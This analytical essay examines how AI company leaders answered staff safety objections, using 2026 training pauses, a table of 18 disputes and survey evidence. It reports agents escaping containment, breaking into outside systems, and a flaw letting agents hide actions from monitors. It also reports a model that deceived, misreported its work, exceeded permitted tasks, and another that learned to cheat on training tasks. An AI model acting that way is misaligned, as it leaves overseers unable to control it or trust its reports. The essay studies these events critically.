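About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time, OpenAI paused work because the containment it had just strengthened had failed. It stopped more work than it had in August, including evaluations and internal use of its best models with tools.

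During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and restarted training on 1 October.

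OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Six days later, the twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers asked him to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight, though it had ended four weeks earlier. METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

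While training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

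Jain also said that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. The long-running model had also caused trouble because it kept trying where earlier models stopped, so training a model to be persistent may make it more likely to work around its limits.

It is unclear whether any employee objected to the launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says that "researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing". The researchers may have argued against the release, in which case leaders fully accommodated them, or they may only have run the tests and reported the scores.

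OpenAI was also under political pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due later that week, and that Florida's attorney general had asked for a court order to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Either could have made a launch less attractive, but Asianet does not report that either caused the decision. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6.

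### Anthropic's pauses

Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading AI labs to reveal that it had paused training because of attacks by its own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It took these steps after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training had resumed.

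Anthropic also described steps it took before those incidents became known. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

That same month, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and most work on new features stopped. This is the clearest case in either company's account of leaders reorganising work because of a staff judgement. The security team seems to have had authority to redirect other people's work, which the employees who complained at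 OpenAI lacked. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the company does not say whether anyone resisted.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some employees wanted the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic wrote in its August post that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had recently signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. It did not name the letter, but it probably meant "Pacing the Frontier", published in July. This was probably also the letter that Jasmine Wang helped to inspire and that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

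Leaders at both companies have supported the general idea. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". In September Altman joined Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in calling for slower development.

There is much less evidence that either company changed anything because of the letter. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the breach and to Astra's test results. Anthropic described its own pauses as pacing inside one company, distinguished this from pacing across the industry, and promised to say more about industry-wide pacing later. The September promises to admit outside assessors could help companies check on one another, but they do not slow AI development.

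Leaders can easily support a request for coordination, because no company has to stop until the others agree to. Anthropic had made a firmer promise, to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but dropped it in February. It still paused some training in the summer, which suggests that the incidents influenced it more than the old promise or the new letter did.

### Why a failed test can stop a launch

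Suppose a company decides in March that a model must stay within its assigned task in 99% of trials, and in September its new model does so in only 96% (both numbers are invented). An executive who wants to launch now has to argue that the company's own standard was wrong. Without that standard, an engineer who found the model too pushy would have to persuade executives who had already chosen a launch date. Other staff can also repeat a test, and its result does not depend on whether anyone likes or trusts the engineer.

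A failed test also leaves a record. If a company's published safety framework requires the test, leaders who ignore the failure could be breaking California's SB 53. Ignoring an engineer's hunch is usually legal.

But leaders set the standards, and OpenAI's chief executive can accept any remaining risk. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop work whenever going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but the company decides what is unacceptable. Jain spoke of "a trade-off" when describing GPT-6.1 Astra, and the news reports give no scores or pass mark, so leaders may have weighed the results instead of applying a fixed rule.

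People can also overrule a test before its result reaches company leaders. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. Anthropic admitted that its models later misbehaved more severely than its pre-release checks had indicated. An employee with a vague worry may therefore be more effective turning it into a test than arguing about it, but that takes time and access to the model. OpenAI's testers had no such test when they felt uneasy about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

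### Short pauses and their cost

There are good reasons to be unimpressed by the pauses. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September one 11 days, and each followed an escape. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products in August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after slowing work on it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

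OpenAI replied that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of the pause. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. The real figure could be much lower because OpenAI could use the chips for other work, and losing time to competitors probably matters more than the money.

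It is a little fairer to judge a pause by whether the company fixes the problem than by its length alone. By this standard the August pause did badly, since an agent got out again three weeks after the largest run restarted. The September pause may have done better, but so far the evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI.

The cancelled release is harder to dismiss as a gesture because it had no end date and GPT-6.1 Astra had not been blamed for any outside attack. The news also came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. But OpenAI had a newly released flagship to sell in the meantime, and it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since businesses will not want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work. Its leaders would face a harder test if customers liked a model and only the safety staff distrusted it.

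## The cases compared: what leaders did and the reasons they gave

The table compares what employees wanted with what they got in the 18 disputes with enough public information, from Google in 2018 to OpenAI in late 2026. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for what happened.

| Case | Objection | Channel | First response | Later change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Maven, 2018 | Cancel a military contract and ban such work | Open letter to the chief executive | Defence of the contract | Non-renewal; a weapons ban until 2025 | Strong |
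| Google: language-model paper, 2020 | Explain who blocked it and why | Email to an executive | Refusal; removal of Gebru | Apology; more legal control of papers | Strong on events, disputed on motive |
| Google: Bard, 2023 | Do not launch yet | Formal risk assessment | Limited launch | None reported | Moderate |
| Microsoft: ethics team, 2022 | Keep the team together | Question at a meeting | Refusal | Elimination of the team | Strong (recording) |
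| Microsoft: Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Withdraw the tool | Internal reports, then letters to the board and a regulator | Refusal | Unclear | Moderate |
| OpenAI: Altman, 2023 | Dismiss him | Memo to directors | Dismissal | Reinstatement in five days | Strong on events, thin on safety reviews |
| OpenAI: Superalignment, 2023–24 | Provide more computing power | Budget requests | Refusal | Dissolution of the team | Moderate |
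| OpenAI: security memo, 2023–24 | Protect secrets better | Memo to colleagues and directors | Official warning, then dismissal | None reported | Weak (mainly the objector's account) |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, 2024 | Allow more time for tests | Requests to executives | Launch on schedule | Promise of more time; new complaints in 2025 | Moderate |
| OpenAI: exit papers, 2024 | End the ban on criticism | Private requests, then leaks | Pressure to sign | End of the ban | Strong (documents) |
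| OpenAI: right to warn, 2024 | Let staff go public about risks | Open letter | No general right | Published reporting policy | Strong |
| OpenAI: flattering update, 2025 | The model "felt" off | Hand testing | Launch | Withdrawal; new launch rule | Strong (company's admission) |
| OpenAI: conversion, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | Court brief; letter to attorneys general | Defence of the plan | Nonprofit control, with conditions | Strong on outcome, weak on staff influence |
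| OpenAI: police warning, 2025 | Report a user | Internal debate | Ban on the account only | Looser reporting rule; apology | Moderate |
| OpenAI: adult mode, 2025–26 | Do not launch | Talks with colleagues | Dismissal, officially for discrimination | Unclear | Weak on motive |
| OpenAI: monitoring, 2026 | Watch new models during tests | Emails to executives | Refusal | Wider monitoring after a breach | Fairly strong |
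| OpenAI: readable reasoning, 2026 | Agree limits on opaque designs; admit assessors | Internal proposals | Discussion, then dismissal of three researchers | Limited assessments; call for shared limits | Strong on events, weak on motive |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Concerns about its behaviour | Test results | Cancelled release | More training | Strong on outcome, thin on what staff asked for |

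Leaders initially gave objectors what they wanted in only two of the 18 disputes, and one of those decisions lasted five days. In about half of the others, leaders later made some concessions, usually after a leak, a public outcry or an accident. These proportions cover only disputes that became public, which may be unusual.

### What went along with accommodation

Publicity preceded many of the changes, including the end of OpenAI's ban on criticism. But Timnit Gebru did not get her job back even after thousands of people signed in her support, and OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model before outsiders knew there was a problem. Publicity seems to work better against policies than against dismissals, perhaps because leaders can rewrite a policy without deciding who was right about a particular employee.

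In the most effective collective action among these cases, more than 700 OpenAI employees defeated a safety objection in November 2023 by threatening to leave unless Altman returned. They had jobs available elsewhere. The employees who signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter made no comparable threat, and the letter had no clear effect. Jasmine Wang counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that they represented 8 to 10% of employees at the leading AI companies, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

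Regulators mattered most when a company needed their consent. OpenAI said it dropped its original conversion plan because of discussions with the two attorneys general and advice from civic leaders. Microsoft could keep offering Copilot Designer after Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, because it didn't need the agency's permission.

A company may act on a failed safety test even when the failure is small. OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Altman told CNBC that the model was only a little worse on some safety evaluations and that the decision was mostly an excess of caution, according to *Άλτμαν* on the Greek site Reporter.gr. Yet when a researcher's test suggested that GPT-4o was too persuasive, OpenAI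 disputed the method and kept the model available. That result came after the launch, when acting on it would have meant withdrawing a product already in use.

Cost explains some of these decisions. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it announced new agents called Dots and a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it still had new products to sell. But leaders decided against calling the Canadian police, which would have cost almost nothing, and OpenAI adopted expensive new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach.

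Nearly every row fits the explanation that leaders gave way when refusing had become worse for them than agreeing. That is close to a truism, since people who change their minds must have found some reason to. The explanation is useful only if an outsider could have identified in advance what leaders stood to lose by refusing, as with the attorneys general's power to block the conversion.

### Competitive pressure

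Executives who refuse a delay often cite competition. They argue that if a careful company waits, it loses customers, then revenue, then the researchers and chips that revenue pays for. A less careful company then takes the lead, sets the industry's habits and builds the most dangerous systems first. By this reasoning, an engineer who wins a delay could make the world less safe.

OpenAI's leaders have often made versions of this argument. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the incentives created by commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

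An invented example shows how careful companies can end up racing. Two companies share a market worth 10 units. If they launch at the same time, each earns 5. If one launches while the other spends another month on safety tests, the early company earns 8 and the late one 2. Every launch without the extra tests also costs each company 2 units, because accidents lead to new regulation and make customers distrust the whole industry.

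| | B delays | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| **A launches early** | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

A earns 1 unit more by launching early, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both launch early and earn 1 unit each, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited.

Even in this example, a company that delays alone does some good, because the public faces one poorly tested product instead of two. To argue that a lone delay makes people less safe, an executive has to show that the rival's larger market share will cause more harm later than the delay prevents now. The example also depends on how much the company that releases early gains. If it earned 6 units of the market instead of 8, A would do better by delaying no matter what B did.

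So it matters whether a rival would have moved first, and what the company would have lost if it had. Good evidence would include a document, written before the decision, showing that the rival had a comparable product and a launch date. Sales figures from earlier delays would show whether lost customers came back. If OpenAI had launched GPT-4o two weeks after Google's developer conference instead of the day before, it would have lost some attention, but nobody has shown that it would have lost its influence over how AGI is built.

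Altman's statements also suggest that this evidence is hard to get. In November he said he did not know whether Anthropic was developing AI safely (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his warning that companies racing without seeing one another's work may invest too little in safety (*奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*). He is probably right about that, but a leader who cannot see a rival's work also cannot be confident that the rival was about to launch.

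The pauses of 2026 are a partial test of whether slowing down hurts a company. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the published accounts give no figure. IT之家 reported that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after postponing its stock-market listing until 2027 to deal with safety first. Investors were evidently still willing to fund it, though it might have raised more without the pause. Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, so the episode does not show what happens when only one company slows down.

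In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

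Those omissions matter a great deal because, without inspectors or penalties, both companies would have the same reason to launch early as before. In the example, a company gains 1 unit by breaking an agreement to delay. If every violation were caught, a penalty of more than 1 unit would deter it. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units. The first threshold is to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Mikita Balesni had been working on a similar agreement when OpenAI dismissed him two months earlier.

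In September, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Taken literally, that principle would rule out refusing better monitoring because of a release schedule, as executives reportedly did earlier in the year.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment offers a safety reason for releasing a product that some employees distrust, whereas competition is at best a reason to accept a risk. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers could not plan "in a vacuum". He said they should release gradually stronger systems and learn from each one, so that nobody has only one chance to get things right.

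This assumes that AI progresses smoothly enough for lessons from today's system to apply to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, states this assumption and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI acknowledged that people who expected sudden jumps in ability saw ChatGPT's release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

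Even if progress is smooth, the argument works only if people can see the harm and the harm is limited and reversible. Users quickly noticed ChatGPT's flattery, but persuasion is much harder to spot. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall model weights that strangers have already copied or reverse a death.

Altman accepted something like these limits in 2023. He wanted society to learn "while the stakes are relatively low", expected OpenAI to become more cautious as it approached AGI, and said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. He also called for independent audits before new releases. By October 2026 he was saying that people who want AI must accept that "some bad things" will happen (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*). That position is reasonable for small harms, but it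 leaves open how bad the harms can get before OpenAI has to change its plans.

Finally, warnings from staff have to count as evidence. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage thought the 2025 statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, an engineer's doubts would almost never delay a release, because proof usually arrives after the harm. Altman (2026) put the burden of proof the other way round in *Our principles*, promising caution under uncertainty and looser limits as evidence accumulates.

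In the same essay, however, he called OpenAI's early fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" and said this was obvious in retrospect. The fear may well have been exaggerated, but delaying a model that has a 5% chance of causing serious harm can be the right choice every time, even though the worry will look misplaced 95 times out of 100.

The argument for iterative deployment does not apply to harm done in testing before release. Such tests are meant to find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. OpenAI could have learned that its agents would attack other systems by testing them on simulated systems, and its 2025 statement recommended testing models "in secure environments with restricted capabilities". As KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported, the company also went without monitoring that its own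 researchers considered important, so it was poorly equipped to learn anything until the damage was done.

In November, Altman nevertheless described the agents' attacks as lessons. He said the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed a New York Times report. A company should learn from its accidents, but learning from them does not justify having taken the risk. It matters a lot whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. California's Attorney General says it was "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, though no court has ruled on the claim.

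OpenAI seems to accept that arguments about safety should start before release. Its *Research and releases* page lists new guidelines for safety cases during training. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Altman and Pachocki's comparison with cars also supports early testing. They wrote that society made cars broadly beneficial with seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests. Manufacturers run crash tests before they sell the cars.

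### Confidentiality and trust

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor that learns how a model works can copy the design without paying for the research. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Secrecy can also help safety if it keeps rivals from copying a design that is hard to monitor.

Explaining its three dismissals in October 2026, OpenAI said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust" but would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, Financial Express reported. The remaining employees don't know what the three did, so they cannot tell which mistakes OpenAI forgives. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it. Employees can therefore learn very little from OpenAI's denial. Wang warned former colleagues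 that they "could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express. She has a grievance, but her point holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss her.

Vague rules probably discourage employees from raising doubts early, when companies can act on them most easily because they haven't yet announced a launch date. An employee with proof of an imminent disaster may speak up whatever the risk to their job, but one who has noticed an odd result and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it matters will be more inclined to keep quiet.

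A clearer rule would list what nobody may share, such as weights, model designs and unfixed flaws, and let employees discuss the rest with approved outsiders. Anthropic's instructions to its staff about METR come close to this. Such a list would protect most secrets, and employees would not have to guess whether a conversation is allowed.

It would not help when explaining the danger means revealing a secret. An employee who thinks a new architecture makes models too hard to monitor can hardly explain why without describing the design. That warning has to go to someone entitled to hear the secret, such as a state attorney general or a board member. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, for example, went to board members.

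### When leaders are right to overrule staff

Leaders cannot stop a launch every time someone objects. If each of the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to any given safe launch, independently of the others, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them objected. A veto for every objector would then block most safe launches, including ones that help people or fix security flaws.

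Objectors also disagree with one another. Some Google employees wanted to stop Bard, while others thought the company had checked it properly. Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner both voted to dismiss Altman but disagreed about whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission. A leader who wanted to defer to safety-minded colleagues would still have had to choose which of them to follow.

Most employees see only part of the evidence. Someone who tests a model for one danger may not know what safeguards another team has built. Even Sutskever, the chief scientist, lacked first-hand knowledge of a central charge in his memo. When Jan Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. If so, neither the critics nor the executives can be sure which precautions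 are necessary.

All this gives leaders good grounds to reject an objection after considering it, but it is a much weaker defence if they never respond to the substance of the objection. OpenAI's reasons for rejecting the finding about GPT-4o's persuasiveness and for not calling the Canadian police may have been wrong, but they were about the danger the employees had raised.

The executives who turned down better monitoring reportedly talked about release dates. John Montgomery at Microsoft probably knew more than the ethics team about the pressure to ship quickly, but no one could have judged from that whether the products were safe.

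## What the public record leaves out

Leaders immediately gave objectors what they wanted in two of the 18 disputes compared above, or 11%. This figure is not a reliable estimate of how often AI company leaders accept safety objections, because the disputes that become public are unrepresentative. An engineer who loses her job after asking for another week of testing has more reason to call a journalist than one who gets the extra week.

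### Quiet agreements and hidden refusals

Several accommodations became public almost by accident. The two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested became known through its chair's court testimony, and Mira Murati's earlier delays came up in a complaint about GPT-4o. A reporter described Google's fix to Gmail's suggested replies only as background to Timnit Gebru's removal.

Other objections succeed without being recognised as objections. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One, a machine learning researcher, worried that his project would let people identify strangers' faces. He told his managers that the team was too understaffed for such a hard task, and steered them towards the safer one of checking whether two photographs show the same person. His managers may remember this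 as a decision about staffing. Another engineer reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his company investigated at once because cranes had recently been in several serious accidents.

But refusals also stay hidden. OpenAI's exit agreements kept some former employees quiet. Private-sector whistleblowers in the United States have no general federal protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Immigration status can also discourage people from speaking out. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie them to an employer, often have to find another job very quickly or leave the country. An interviewee who worked in the aid sector said their contract prevented a director from firing them, but the director warned them that their career there was "pretty much over".

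Some engineers resist without telling anyone. One respondent, asked to build a system to get around spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. Another only pretended to finish a task. Their managers never heard an objection, so they could not respond to one.

Companies have good reasons to publicise their restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their training pauses in 2026. A company gains much less from announcing that it went ahead with a launch despite internal objections.

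### Two companies with the same public record

An invented example shows how far the public record can mislead. Suppose employees at one company raise 100 safety objections, and leaders accommodate 60, override 30 and remove the objector in the other 10. If 2% of the accommodations, 20% of the overrides and 80% of the removals become public, the public would hear on average about 1.2 accommodations, 6 overrides and 8 removals.

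At a second company, leaders accommodate only 20 objections and override 70, but the chances of publicity are different.

| | Accommodations | Overrides | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, actual number | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of becoming public | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| **Expected public cases** | **1.2** | **6** | **8** |
| Second company, actual number | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Chance of becoming public | 6% | about 8.6% | 80% |
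| **Expected public cases** | **1.2** | **6** | **8** |

In both cases the public hears about roughly 15 disputes, and accommodations make up about 8% of them. Among all disputes, the share is 60% at the first company and 20% at the second.

Collecting more public cases would not help tell the two companies apart. If each had 1,000 objections, both public records would grow tenfold and still match. Distinguishing them requires knowing how much more likely refusals are than agreements to become public. Refusals are ten times as likely at the first company and about 1.4 times as likely at the second. Nobody has measured this for a real AI company, so counting public cases cannot establish how often leaders accommodate objections.

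Public cases can still disprove a claim that something never happens. For example, OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. One well-documented case of someone being dismissed for doing so would disprove this, even if the case were unusual.

Even the true rate could mislead, because objections ask for very different things. Widder and colleagues found that engineers had more success with bugs than with concerns about a whole product or business. One interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the company's entire business. If the first company's 60 accommodations were all small fixes and its 30 overrides all rejected requests to delay a launch, its leaders would have accommodated most objections but overridden every one about the decisions that matter most.

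### Why later concessions look common

Counting only disputes that became public can also make leaders look more responsive than they are. In about half of the known disputes where leaders first refused, they later gave some ground, often after the dispute had become public. Suppose leaders refuse 100 objections and ten of those refusals become public. If leaders later give way in five of the ten public cases and five of the 90 private ones, they concede in half of the public cases but only 10% of all cases.

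The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, studied six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is known. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed in every case. AIWI cautions that its findings apply only to those cases. The caution matters because someone who never goes outside the company is unlikely to become a publicly known whistleblower.

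AIWI also counts limited responses as change. It notes that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, which Shane Jones had asked it to do, but later updated some safety features. That is some improvement, and more than was evident when he wrote his letters. AIWI thinks Gebru's case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, but she had asked for something different, and she lost her job.

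### Why so many of the cases come from OpenAI

OpenAI accounts for 13 of the 18 disputes. Google has three, Microsoft has two, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI have none. OpenAI may have more disputes, since it has released products quickly and reorganised its safety teams often. Its disputes may also be more likely to become public, since its former employees have been unusually willing to talk, several parties have sued it, and reporters pay close attention to the maker of ChatGPT.

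Litigation probably explains how much is known about the disputes better than it explains how many are known. Almost all of the 13 disputes became public through reporters, open letters, the people involved or OpenAI itself. Lawyers then obtained testimony that added detail about some of them, especially the attempt to remove Sam Altman. No comparable trial has required Anthropic's senior staff to testify about their arguments with one another.

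The lack of cases from other companies is poor evidence that their employees are content. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a colleague's reaction in a group chat: "It’s what we’ve all been saying." The article draws on a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Those requests are internal safety objections, and most would probably have stayed private if Coxon had resigned quietly.

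Executives may have answered some of those requests sympathetically. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended the meeting. But accounts from a dozen people willing to talk to a reporter cannot show how common such requests are at each company, or whether OpenAI's leaders refuse more of them than Anthropic's do.

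### What surveys can add

A survey can reach people whose disputes never made the news. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm. In it, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

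The 82% figure is weaker than the headline suggests. It counts anyone who had ever stayed silent about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy, so it would include a worker who doubted a marketing claim and said nothing, or someone who raised nine concerns but not a tenth. The article's key points give no sample size or response rate, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of the companies that build the most advanced models.

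A survey's response rate matters because people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 have kept quiet about a safety concern. If half of those 100 answer the survey but only 5% of the other 900 do, 50 of the 95 respondents, or 53%, will report having kept quiet, although only 10% of all employees did. The survey could also underestimate the share if the employees who are most afraid to speak to their managers are also afraid to answer surveys.

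AIWI designed its own survey to reduce that fear. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take it. The questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from speaking up and what happens when they do. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. Respondents can skip any question, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device. The survey also includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to catch impostors.

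This design is more promising than a general poll of AI workers, and AIWI plans to publish a report. But because people can join through a public web page, the response rate will be hard to calculate. AIWI also says it will not compare companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer. Respondents therefore have no reason to make an employer look good or bad, but the survey will not show whether OpenAI has more disputes than its rivals.

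Studies of other workplaces suggest that silence is common outside AI too. The consultancy Radical Candor surveyed 600 American employees and found that 60% hesitated to voice concerns, according to Mediafax's *Sondaj cu rezultat surprinzător în SUA*. Hesitating is different from staying silent, so the gap between this figure and Movchan's 82% does not show that AI companies are worse.

People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for surveillance of citizens. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Some developers evidently go along with a project and regret it later, so their managers never have an objection to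 respond to.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed people who make software about their own experience. Of 217 respondents, 57% said their organisation's software raised ethical concerns. Of the 181 who answered another question, 38% said someone had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. These figures show that there is plenty to object to, but they don't show how leaders responded. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", but that report doesn't show how leaders responded either.

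The software company GoTo did ask what happened after people spoke up, but it asked office workers and IT managers about mistakes made by AI tools they use. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports that 14% had told a leader about an AI error and been told to keep it quiet. That appears to be a share of all respondents, so the rate among those who reported an error could be higher. If only 28% had reported one, for example, half of them would have been told to keep it quiet.

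A better survey of AI companies would ask each employee about the last safety concern they had, whether they raised it, with whom, and what that person did. This would measure what happens to a typical concern, whereas Movchan measured how many people had ever kept one to themselves. A random sample of 200 employees would estimate a percentage to within about seven points, if nearly all of them answered honestly.

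Such a survey would need to include people who had left. In the first invented company, leaders removed ten objectors. A survey of current staff would miss those ten and show that leaders accommodated 60 of 90 objections, or 67%. Surveys of current employees can therefore make a company look better than it is, which is the opposite of the usual effect of newspaper coverage.

### What companies could publish

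Companies already hold much of the missing information. A company with a reporting channel could publish how many safety concerns it received in a year, how many led to a change, how long it took to reply, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. It could do this without naming anyone or revealing a model's design, though a small company might have to group its figures to keep individuals from being identified.

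So far, outsiders have mostly had to ask companies for their whistleblowing policies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, published companies' answers to questions about whistleblowing. It asked whether their policies explicitly covered breaches of their own safety frameworks, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators. A tester who thinks executives are rushing a launch may have a complaint about pressure without knowing of any broken law.

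AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems, not on how well they work, because outsiders cannot assess a policy they have not seen. A published policy can expose a weakness that employees should know about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

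A published whistleblowing policy does not show what happens to the people who use it. AIWI argues in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* that the public also needs to know the outcomes. It says every insider it has spoken to supports publication, but insiders who talk to a whistleblowing group are more likely than most to agree with it.

Even good outcome figures could be misread. A company that receives 40 reports one year and 80 the next may have become more dangerous, or its employees may have started to trust the reporting channel. An anonymous survey could help separate these explanations by showing how many employees had a concern they did not report.

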